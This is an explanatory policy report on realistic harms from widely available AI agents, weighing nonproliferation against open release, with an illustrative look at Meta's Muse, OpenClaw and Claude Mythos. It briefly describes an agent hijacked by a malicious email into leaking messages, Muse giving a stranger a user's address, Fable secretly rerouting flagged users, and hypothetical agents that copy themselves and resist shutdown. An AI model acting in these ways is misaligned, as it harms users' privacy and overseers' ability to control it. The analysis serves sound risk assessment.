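# Realistic Harms from Widely Available Autonomous AI Agents and How to Assess Them

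## What autonomous agents are and how they reach people

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it. A chatbot built on such a model returns an answer and the user decides what to do next, whereas an agent can send the email, move the file or pay the bill itself. Companies offer agents to the public free or by subscription, and anyone with a suitable computer can download the parts and assemble one. Developers promote agents for errands, research and office work. The same abilities could help someone steal, stalk or break into computers, and an agent given a legitimate task can also do unintended damage.

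*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) finds that definitions of AI agents vary considerably in scope and emphasis. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts developer Simon Willison's short definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria to decide which products to include in its survey of 30 leading agents. A system must work with minimal oversight, break a broad objective into smaller ones, change things in its surroundings, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. A chatbot that only searches the web and summarises what it finds does not qualify.

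People still set the broad goals of present-day agents, as Rickli and Knappe point out, and the software works out how to reach them, so none of this means that agents have purposes of their own. Words like "choose" and "pursue" are best read as shorthand for computation, with no claim about intentions, which is how Staufer and colleagues use them.

### How an agent books a trip

Suppose someone asks an agent for a train to Lyon in time for a noon meeting on Thursday and one night in a hotel, for under 300 euros in total. The model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a second program to look at a calendar or timetable for it. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) calls this program the agent wrapper. The wrapper sends the model the user's request with a list and description of the available tools. The model then produces either a message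 for the user or a specially formatted request for a tool, such as the calendar. The wrapper runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which produces the next request. This repeats through the timetable, fares and hotel search until the model produces a closing message or the software reaches its limit on the number of steps.

The agent plans inside this loop. If the early train has sold out, that fact enters the text, and the model's next output may be a search for trains on Wednesday evening, even though nobody wrote a rule for sold-out trains. This flexibility makes the agent useful, but it also causes trouble because nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do.

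An agent's memory consists of notes that the software keeps (the user's home city, a preference for aisle seats, past conversations) and adds to the model's input when relevant, before the model starts. Many agents also use what Pirch and colleagues describe as skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a certain kind of task, sometimes with extra programs attached. Online marketplaces offer more than a million of them. A skill resembles a recipe more than a program, because the model's output during the task still determines which tools run. A timer or an incoming message can start the loop instead of a person, so the agent in the example could check fares every morning without further instructions from its user.

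Permissions determine what an agent's tools can access, and they can be weak or strong. The weak form is a written instruction to the model, such as "never share the user's passport number", which makes a bad output less likely but cannot block it. The strong form is software outside the model that blocks an action whatever the model produces. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, relies heavily on the strong form in its consumer agent, Muse. Sheasha (2026), a Meta vice-president, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent runs in an isolated compartment of a cloud computer dedicated to one user, never receives the user's real passwords, and connects to the outside world only through a checking program it cannot override. Sheasha adds that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

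The traveller has several chances to step in. Before the start, she decides which accounts to connect and how much the agent may spend. While it works, she may be able to watch or stop it. At the checkout, the better-known consumer products ask her to approve the purchase. Meta, for example, requires a separate approval for each Muse purchase, even if the user has saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Other agents give their users less control. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four had none despite running on their own. With five of the 30, users could not easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. The team based these counts on public documentation and did not test the products, so some agents may have stop controls that the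 documentation doesn't mention.

The same team grades autonomy by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. One product can span most of that range. A user of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can go from asking a question to starting real transactions in the same chat window, and may not notice the change.

### Three ways agents spread

Most members of the public who use agents do so through an app, while the software runs on a company's own machines. Meta launched one such agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up and that a quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). The figure had passed 11 million by 9 November (Ingham,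 *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026). But the number of accounts overstates regular use. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal data, reported that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week at some point in its first weeks.

OpenAI released its competing agents, called Dots, to Pro subscribers in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited start would help OpenAI learn how people used it. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Businesses had started trying agents earlier. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least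 experimenting with them.

A host can stage a release like that because it keeps control of the product, which also lets it monitor, correct or withdraw the agent later. Meta runs separate models that check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for attacks and dangerous requests. It can also change or shut down the service for everyone at once, but it cannot take back an email that an agent has already sent.

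Control is more complicated when one company sells the agent and another supplies the model. This is common, since nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. HubSpot, a business software firm, lets its customers configure agents that run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer could each stop such an agent, but none of them has a full view of it. For example, HubSpot cannot foresee every use a customer will make of the agents, and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves.

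Open-weight models spread differently because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, or weights. Rescorla counts DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, all from Chinese developers, among the good ones. Casper and Mindermann (2026) estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months on common benchmarks. The smallest open-weight models run on a laptop, while the most capable need specialised hardware.

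Whoever runs the computer a model is on can monitor the model. A hosting company can keep records and turn customers away, but when users run the model themselves, nobody else need know what it is doing. The developer of a downloadable model can publish an improved version or take down the download page, but neither step changes the copies people already have. Casper and Mindermann, whose document came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 specialists, describe the spread of risk after such a model is released as irreversible and its safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

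A downloaded model needs a wrapper to work as an agent, and people can get that free as well. The best-known example, OpenClaw, appeared in November 2025 and runs on the user's own device, with access to files, email, calendars and whatever else the user connects. Pirch and colleagues note that by May 2026 more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, making it the sixth most-starred project there. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it, so a better sign of real use is the number of copies reachable from the public internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, puts that number at roughly 500,000 in late March 2026, which excludes copies that owners kept private.

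Who controls this kind of software depends on the model behind it. OpenClaw users commonly connect it to a hosted model with a paid key. The model's provider then sees the requests and can cancel the key, but it can't control the tools on the user's machine. If the user runs an open-weight model at home, only the user can stop the agent. The volunteers and companies who maintain the wrapper can publish a fix, but each user has to install it. Pirch and colleagues judge that, among publicly available agents, those of the OpenClaw type give outsiders the widest range of ways to attack and have the least central governance.

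### Where harm comes from and what form it takes

Misuse means deliberately using an agent to cause harm. Rickli and Knappe argue that if a single founder can use agents to do the work of a company, others could use the same capacity for hostile purposes.

Unintended agent harm is harm that the user did not ask for. It may come from an error, from the way the agent chooses to carry out a task, or from a third party who hijacks the agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Rescorla describes a malicious email that causes an email agent to leak its owner's messages. A milder incident occurred within weeks of Muse's launch. Matt Robb had asked Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace, and the agent negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that a stranger was on the way. Sood, who described the case in *This Meta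 Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026), found it unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones Robb had already given it. Either way, a check on purchases would not have helped, because Robb was selling, and the harm was to his control over his address.

Some harms arise only when many agents act together. Casper and Mindermann list errors that pass from agent to agent, cascading failures, and small harms that add up through shared components. For example, thousands of shopping agents running on one model could all mistake the same false listing for a bargain. Each mistake would be trivial alone, and no user would have intended harm. Heavy dependence on three families of models makes such correlated failures more plausible.

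The forms of harm are mostly old ones:

- intrusion and extortion, meaning a break-in to computer systems, often followed by a demand for money
- fraud
- harassment and influence, which runs from the abuse of one person to attempts to steer what large numbers of people believe
- surveillance, the gathering and piecing together of information about people who have not agreed to it
- physical harm, from a tampered household device up to weapons

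A harm's source and its form vary independently. A thief's agent might empty a victim's bank account, but so might the victim's own agent after a fake shop deceives it. The source matters when choosing a remedy, because banning malicious users does not prevent an honest user's mistake.

### When a harm is realistic

A harm from autonomous agents is realistic enough to deserve attention only if someone is motivated to cause it, the method works outside a demonstration, and the loss would not have happened anyway. Many people who could cause damage do not want to, and many schemes fail for practical reasons, such as a bank blocking the transfer. A swindler who starts using an agent instead of writing his own messages adds no harm if he still cheats the same ten people, but if he now cheats fifty, the agent accounts for the additional forty.

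This test also applies to accidents, except that nobody has to want the harm. Somebody only needs an ordinary reason to give an agent the access that makes the harm possible, which is an easy condition to meet with more than 10 million Muse accounts.

A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause which harm, by what general route, and what stands in the way. Uplift is how much using AI improves a person's or group's performance at a task. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. High uplift may add little marginal risk if the task was never what held criminals back. Safeguards are measures that hinder misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and banning offenders. The approval button at a checkout instead protects the user from the agent.

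People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about what to do. Some want to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of general reach, a policy called nonproliferation, after the arms control term. Others favour open release, with at most a short delay while defenders prepare, and would put the effort into stronger defences. A third group worries less about who has an agent than about the serious harm it could do without any malicious user. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much agents add to what criminals and states could already do, whether they put mass-casualty attacks within reach of small groups, how soon the strongest capabilities appear in downloadable models, and whether defenders can keep pace. People also disagree about whether "weapon" is an accurate word for an agent and whether using it leads to better policy.

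## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities out of general reach

Governments deter one another by threatening retaliation, but such threats work badly against a small group that nobody can identify or that does not care about surviving. The case for nonproliferation is that if a government cannot reliably change what such people want, it has to limit what they can do. The fullest version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They would leave the great powers to deter each other and would keep the most dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

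Hendrycks and colleagues sort dual-use technologies, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, by whether they help attackers or defenders more. They want technology that favours defenders to spread widely, and would hold back only technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. A model with the skills of an expert virologist belongs to that restricted class, while an agent that books trains is well outside it.

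### The five premises

The argument comes down to five claims:

1. AI models are getting better at tasks that matter for mass harm, such as engineering pathogens and breaking into infrastructure.
2. Some people want to cause mass harm and lack the skill.
3. Defences have gaps that take a long time to close.
4. A single successful attack could be catastrophic.
5. Nobody can recall a model after its weights become public.

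If all five are true, waiting for proof of harm before restricting a model is a mistake, because restriction would no longer work by the time there was proof.

Few people dispute that AI models are becoming more capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory know-how in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models came within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. There is less agreement about how well such scores predict what an attacker could do in a real laboratory, which takes more than answering questions.

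Both sides also agree that open weights cannot be recalled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says they have "no undo button". *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a milder case in which a developer has shared the weights with only a limited group. Authorities might then stop further spread, but they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Future agents could make recall harder still if they become able to obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down, although some agents with those abilities could spread widely and do little damage.

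Some people clearly want to cause mass harm. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with AI assistance could do far worse. The disagreement is over whether a lack of expertise is the main thing holding such groups back, and the Aum attack can support either answer. The cult made and used a chemical weapon with limited expertise and no AI, so better advice might have raised the death toll. But making and spreading sarin also required premises, materials and people, which a model does not supply.

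The sharpest dispute is over whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than a new pathogen takes to spread. In computing they stress patch lag, the delay between the discovery of a software flaw and everyone installing the fix. Patch lag is a small problem for a web browser such as Chrome, which updates often. But a power station may run software whose maker has gone out of business, on machines that cannot stop for an update, so an old flaw can stay open for years or decades. Supporters of open release reply that broad access strengthens defenders too. On this evidence, the claim that defence lags behind attack is sound for pathogens and neglected infrastructure but weak for software that updates itself.

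Whether one successful attack could be catastrophic also depends on the field. A pathogen multiplies after its release, so one small attack can become a pandemic. A computer intrusion would have to disable something like electricity or water for a long time to do comparable damage. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning goes a little too far, because the lack of such misuse is some evidence that the models released so far are safe, though it tells us little about more capable ones.

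### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures for the chips that AI models need, the models' weights, and the services through which the public uses the models.

They call control of the chips "compute security". Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence that identified each buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips' locations matched the records. Changes to the built-in software could let a chip detect its approximate location and switch itself off in a forbidden country. They focus on chips because chips are physical objects, and because the computing power spent on a model has a correlation above 95% with its benchmark performance.

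This measure hinders people who want to build a powerful model more than people who want to run one. *The Closing Window* judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored computer cluster. Chip controls have not stopped capable developers either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 while under severe export restrictions and claimed that it rivalled the leading closed models.

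Information security is meant to stop well-funded terrorists from stealing a model's weights and the research behind them, and to stop employees who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to secure the laboratories against a superpower's spies, because that could take years and would drive out the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They think publicly releasing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction is potentially a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make a bioweapon. They therefore want an international agreement never to release the weights of a model with the abilities of an expert virologist.

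Such an agreement needs rivals to cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues think they will, out of self-preservation, as the United States and Russia did over loosely guarded nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. This slightly supports the prediction, though it is far short of an agreement on which models nobody may publish.

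The third measure, called AI security, covers models that people reach through a company's service. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and checks who its customers are. A virologist with a verified need could get fuller access than a new anonymous account. Governments would test the safeguards, since much of the knowledge needed to judge them is secret. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause significant harm, rather than require developers to have a licence to operate. AI security depends on information security because safeguards are easy to remove from downloaded weights.

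### Hacking skill for almost anyone

The argument became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and gave access only to selected companies. Naveen Krishnan, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, argues in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026) that such a model offers "nearly anyone a coercive power" that only the strongest governments used to have.

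Krishnan's reasoning starts from an imbalance. An attacker needs only one usable flaw in a target, but a defender has to find and repair all of them, and every repair must go through procurement, certification and testing. Faster discovery therefore helps attackers sooner than defenders. The authorities cannot simply give the model to every hospital and water company, because the skill that finds flaws for repair also finds them for attack, and most of those organisations lack the staff to act on the results. The skill is also spreading. Krishnan cites Anthropic's own estimate that others would match the model within six to 18 months, and considers even 18 months optimistic. The six-month mark passed in October 2026.

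He compares this with the criminal group DarkSide's 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier. That attack took experienced operators, a password from an earlier data breach and an extensive criminal organisation to collect the ransom. He expects a motivated amateur with an advanced model to need far less time. His argument is convincing for the intrusion but less so for the rest of the crime, since a model that finds software flaws may still be unable to collect and hide a ransom.

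"Coercive power" may also be too strong. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ee, Rosen and colleagues cite a count of dealings between rival states from 2000 to 2014 in which cyber operations won political concessions only 4% of the time. Such threats are hard to make credible because a state that proves it is inside an enemy's network usually loses its access. Ee and colleagues doubt that better agents will change this. Extortion for money works differently, because the criminal has already locked the victim's files and doesn't need to prove access. Krishnan's claim therefore fits ransom better than political blackmail.

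Ee and colleagues look further ahead, to what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that can carry out multi-stage cyber campaigns by themselves at a level comparable to today's top criminal hacking groups or groups working for states. At a minimum, such an agent could do what about ten experienced hackers could do over several months with a budget of up to a million dollars. Agents that help with only one step of an intrusion, or that need a person to direct them, do not qualify. The concept covers both the danger that hostile people could use such an agent and the danger that its operators could lose control of it and it could attack on its own.

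They extend past trends, a method they admit is naive, and estimate that the first such agents will arrive between 2028 and 2030. They expect the United States and China to have these agents first. In an illustrative timeline, other states and perhaps organised criminals follow one to three years later, and technically skilled individuals with a few thousand dollars to spend follow within three to seven years.

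Their seven recommendations serve three goals. To understand the threat, governments should track how capable these agents are becoming and set common rules for reporting incidents. To defend against it, they should fund research, strengthen utilities and hospitals that cannot afford good security, and tighten control over access to models, computing power and finance. To keep their own use responsible, they should agree on off-limits targets, such as civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems, and fund research into controlling these agents. Restricting access is only one part of this programme, and the restrictions vary with risk: open access for low-risk capabilities, vetting for the middle range, and refusal by default for the most dangerous.

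### When a restriction is worth its cost

A restriction also stops people who meant no harm, so someone has to decide when it is worth it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a test. They divide misuse into stages. Somebody gains a capability and misuses it, the misuse does harm, and society responds. They generally prefer to act late, for example by removing a fake image or prosecuting its maker, because by then it is clearer who is doing wrong. In a shorter summary, Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, give three conditions that favour acting early, on the capability itself:

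- the possible harm is especially large
- measures at later stages would not do enough
- the restriction can single out misuse and leave most legitimate use alone

The case is strongest when all three hold, but they do not require all three.

They also express the trade-off as a product of two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares how much the restriction reduces misuse with how much it reduces legitimate use. If the product is above one, the harm the restriction prevents exceeds the benefit it removes.

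Suppose a model has one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.5. Withholding the model blocks both kinds of use equally, so the targetedness ratio is 1, the product is 0.5, and withholding does more harm than good. A filter that blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 40, which raises the product to 20. If each misuse instead did 5,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the value ratio would be 5, and even complete withholding would do more good than harm. The prospect of mass casualties therefore carries great weight in the argument, because it can justify crude restrictions that would be unreasonable for fraud. The weak point is that nobody has good figures for rare catastrophes, and the conclusion depends largely on the figure chosen.

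Real filters can be much worse than the one in the example. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, so it flagged AI text less than three times as often as human text. They expect spear phishing, where a criminal tailors a deceptive message to one victim, to be hard to block at the model because the text looks much like honest marketing. They still think some restrictions may be warranted, such as offering advanced models only through a service that logs suspicious requests and can limit users who keep making them, though better screening of incoming mail may do more. They also favour restricting models that can design toxins, where the harm is severe and later measures are weak, but they think checks on orders for dangerous chemicals probably matter more even there.

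### Denial and delay

Nonproliferation can mean keeping a capability from most people permanently or only until defences are ready, and its supporters mostly want the latter. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" but gives time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Their proposed ban on releasing expert-level virology models, however, has no end date. Anderljung and Hazell set no time limit on restrictions in general, and would prefer that a few tools, such as programs made to produce sexual fakes of real people, did not exist. Ee and colleagues reject permanent denial of cyber capabilities as too hard to enforce and too burdensome for legitimate users, and argue for delay. Krishnan regards the spread of advanced hacking as inevitable. He wants one senior official to have power over all the agencies involved, and wants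 software flaws to be shared and fixed much faster, starting with a pilot in the most critical sectors. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, objects that even using the word "nonproliferation" encourages governments to pursue the wrong goal.

Delay has value only if it slows the right people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by assuming that each group a developer shuts out looks for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's model, and finds one after a random time. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the average rate per year at which it finds them. That chance is also the share of the capability's full benefit that an open release would add for the group. Under the model's starting assumptions, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year, an open release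 would add 39% of the full benefit for the attackers, 50% for the defenders, and nearly all of it for an amateur with no other source.

These rates are assumptions, but the pattern holds for any similar ones. Withholding a model works best against people with few alternatives, and lone extremists and small terrorist groups have fewer than state agencies or rich criminal gangs. The case for nonproliferation is therefore stronger for biological attacks by small groups than for hacking, where many of the most dangerous attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere.

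A head start for selected defenders helps only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. If attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate and a typical defender needs six months on average, a six-month head start gives the defender about a 52% chance of finishing in time. Never releasing the model would raise that chance only to 68%, because attackers would still find substitutes. If defenders instead worked twice as fast, they would have a 74% chance with the same six-month head start.

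## The case for open release, stronger defences and short delays

In Commey's model, doubling the speed of repairs gave defenders a better chance than withholding the capability permanently. Most critics of nonproliferation would expect that result, because they think effort spent keeping a model away from dangerous people would usually do more good protecting those people's targets. They disagree about delay. Some would publish a model's weights unless there is good evidence that publication adds risk. Others want to hold back the most capable models for a limited time and use that time to prepare.

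Few people on any side want to ban open-weight models altogether. The debate intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued that the United States should build an open ecosystem reaching every sector of the economy, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Both sides have money at stake, since Microsoft and Nvidia sell the computing power that open models run on and Anthropic sells access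 to closed ones. They still disagree about how to treat models that may be dangerous, and who has to prove that they are.

### Measuring what a release adds

Supporters of open release usually argue from marginal risk, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that idea into a method. The 25 researchers ask analysts to take one kind of misuse at a time and go through six steps:

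1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, with what resources and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
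6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Spam filters can catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes such emails may add less harm than its fluency suggests. The added harm also depends on what the analyst compares the release with. An open-weight model may add a lot compared with a web search, but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get round. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming, without checking, that closed models are safer.

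They applied the method to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could not, on their own, show that open-weight models had increased the risk to society, though the team stresses that this does not make them wrong. One found that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. In a summary for Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, the team calls an MIT study that made no comparison with information already online "a cautionary tale".

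The method doesn't always support open release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases and reached opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and the team knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Older software had already produced such images, including more than 100,000 from a single Telegram bot, but open-weight image models let people with no expertise make them of a chosen person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so the team thought it too late to stop them spreading. They recommended targeting the distribution of the images and of models specially adapted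 to make them.

The finding on software flaws is nearly three years old. It explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos Preview puts the last assumption in doubt, so by the team's own method someone needs to redo the analysis.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that analysts should judge openness by its marginal risk. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users can later train away a model's safeguards.

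### What openness is good for

Kapoor and colleagues list five benefits of open release to weigh against its risks. Openness lets people other than the developer decide what a model may do. It helps innovation, because a hospital or bank can adapt a model to its private data without sharing it. It helps science, because researchers can examine a model's internals and rerun experiments on a version that no company can retire. Outsiders can also inspect the model for faults. Finally, openness can reduce dependence on a few suppliers, and with it the risk of correlated failures.

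Each benefit has limits. Open developers usually don't see how people use their models, so they get less feedback for improving them. Some research needs the training data, which weights alone do not provide. Open models will also do little to reduce the power of the few companies that make AI chips. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the economic benefits are largely undocumented. This is a problem for anyone who favours release by default, because the evidence is thin for the benefits as well as the risks. The method has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and its inventors do not present it as a complete guide to release decisions.

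### Why restrictions might keep growing

Two members of that team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026). They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is too abnormal a technology for ordinary rules. Kapoor and Narayanan use three criteria to judge how "extraordinary" a government intervention is. The first is whether it acts on expected harm rather than harm that has occurred. The second is whether it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. The third is whether it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. Meeting one criterion can be enough to make an intervention extraordinary, and the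 more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept some restrictions. They consider voluntary testing before release one of the milder ones, and think it could give defenders useful time. But they object to permanently keeping a capability from the public, because they think such a policy can only become more intrusive. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but it could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and rivals can match a leading model within months. A government determined to keep a capability restricted would have to limit open-weight models, then paid access to capable closed ones, and then perhaps approve every new release. It would face the same pressure to impose restrictions with the next powerful digital technology. Kapoor and Narayanan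 therefore ask supporters of restriction to specify in advance where they would stop.

That is a fair demand, and the argument is strong against a ban with no end date. It is weaker against a delay of a few months, since nobody has to keep tightening a restriction that is about to expire. The history in the essay is also mixed, with restrictions on information shrinking as well as growing. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but the final law covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also eventually relaxed its controls on encryption software.

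Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in those checks. To protect computer networks, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. These measures help wherever an attack comes from. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that relying on nonproliferation creates single points of failure. One leak of a model's weights can defeat the whole policy, and if few models exist, a flaw in one exposes everything built on it, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

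*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also raises a concern about who will control AI. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The software passed risky requests to an older model. It told users about the switch unless it flagged them for possibly using Fable's answers to train a rival model. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible too. On 12 June Amazon told the White House about a way round Fable's safeguards. The government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both because the rule was too complicated to follow.

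That order was extraordinary on all three counts of Kapoor and Narayanan's test. The Stimson Center points out that a government can use such powers to discipline a company it dislikes, and that other countries may turn to Chinese models if Washington can cut off their access at will. It concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

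In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner accepts the main premises of the case for nonproliferation but disagrees about what restriction can achieve as costs fall. She also criticises supporters of open models who show that restriction would fail and then stop there, because showing this does not reduce the danger.

A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. Frontier models stay expensive to build because developers keep spending more to advance them. A government can find out who is building them by watching a small number of enormous computing clusters. But a fixed capability becomes cheaper every year as training methods and chips improve. Preventing terrorist misuse means controlling a fixed capability, because an attacker who has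 enough help to succeed doesn't need the best model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how fast the cost of training a model can fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. By 2022 the company Mosaic was advertising a model that it said performed equally well and cost about 90% less to train. At that rate the cost halves about every seven months, and a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. The rate will differ between capabilities, but any steady fall eventually makes training cheap. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

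For the same reason, she thinks chip export controls would not stop someone with eight chips in a basement, although they could limit how many organisations can build the largest clusters.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power companies could rework their security, software makers could build the newest models into widely used defensive tools, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner offers these as rough ideas and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

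Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of equivalent models, which Toner supports as a limited form of nonproliferation. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people with a hazardous task. If researchers forecast a capability six months before it first appears, and it then takes a year to spread, defenders have 18 months to prepare.

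Some strong supporters of open models also value the delay. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, opposes any general ban but calls the lag between closed and open models "a total blessing". Many people who speak of nonproliferation hold a position close to Toner's. When she presses them, she often finds that they want a delay of a year or two and worry at least as much about losing control of AI as about misuse. She thinks they would be more credible if they argued for that directly.

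### What to do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan the preparations. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. This is similar to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

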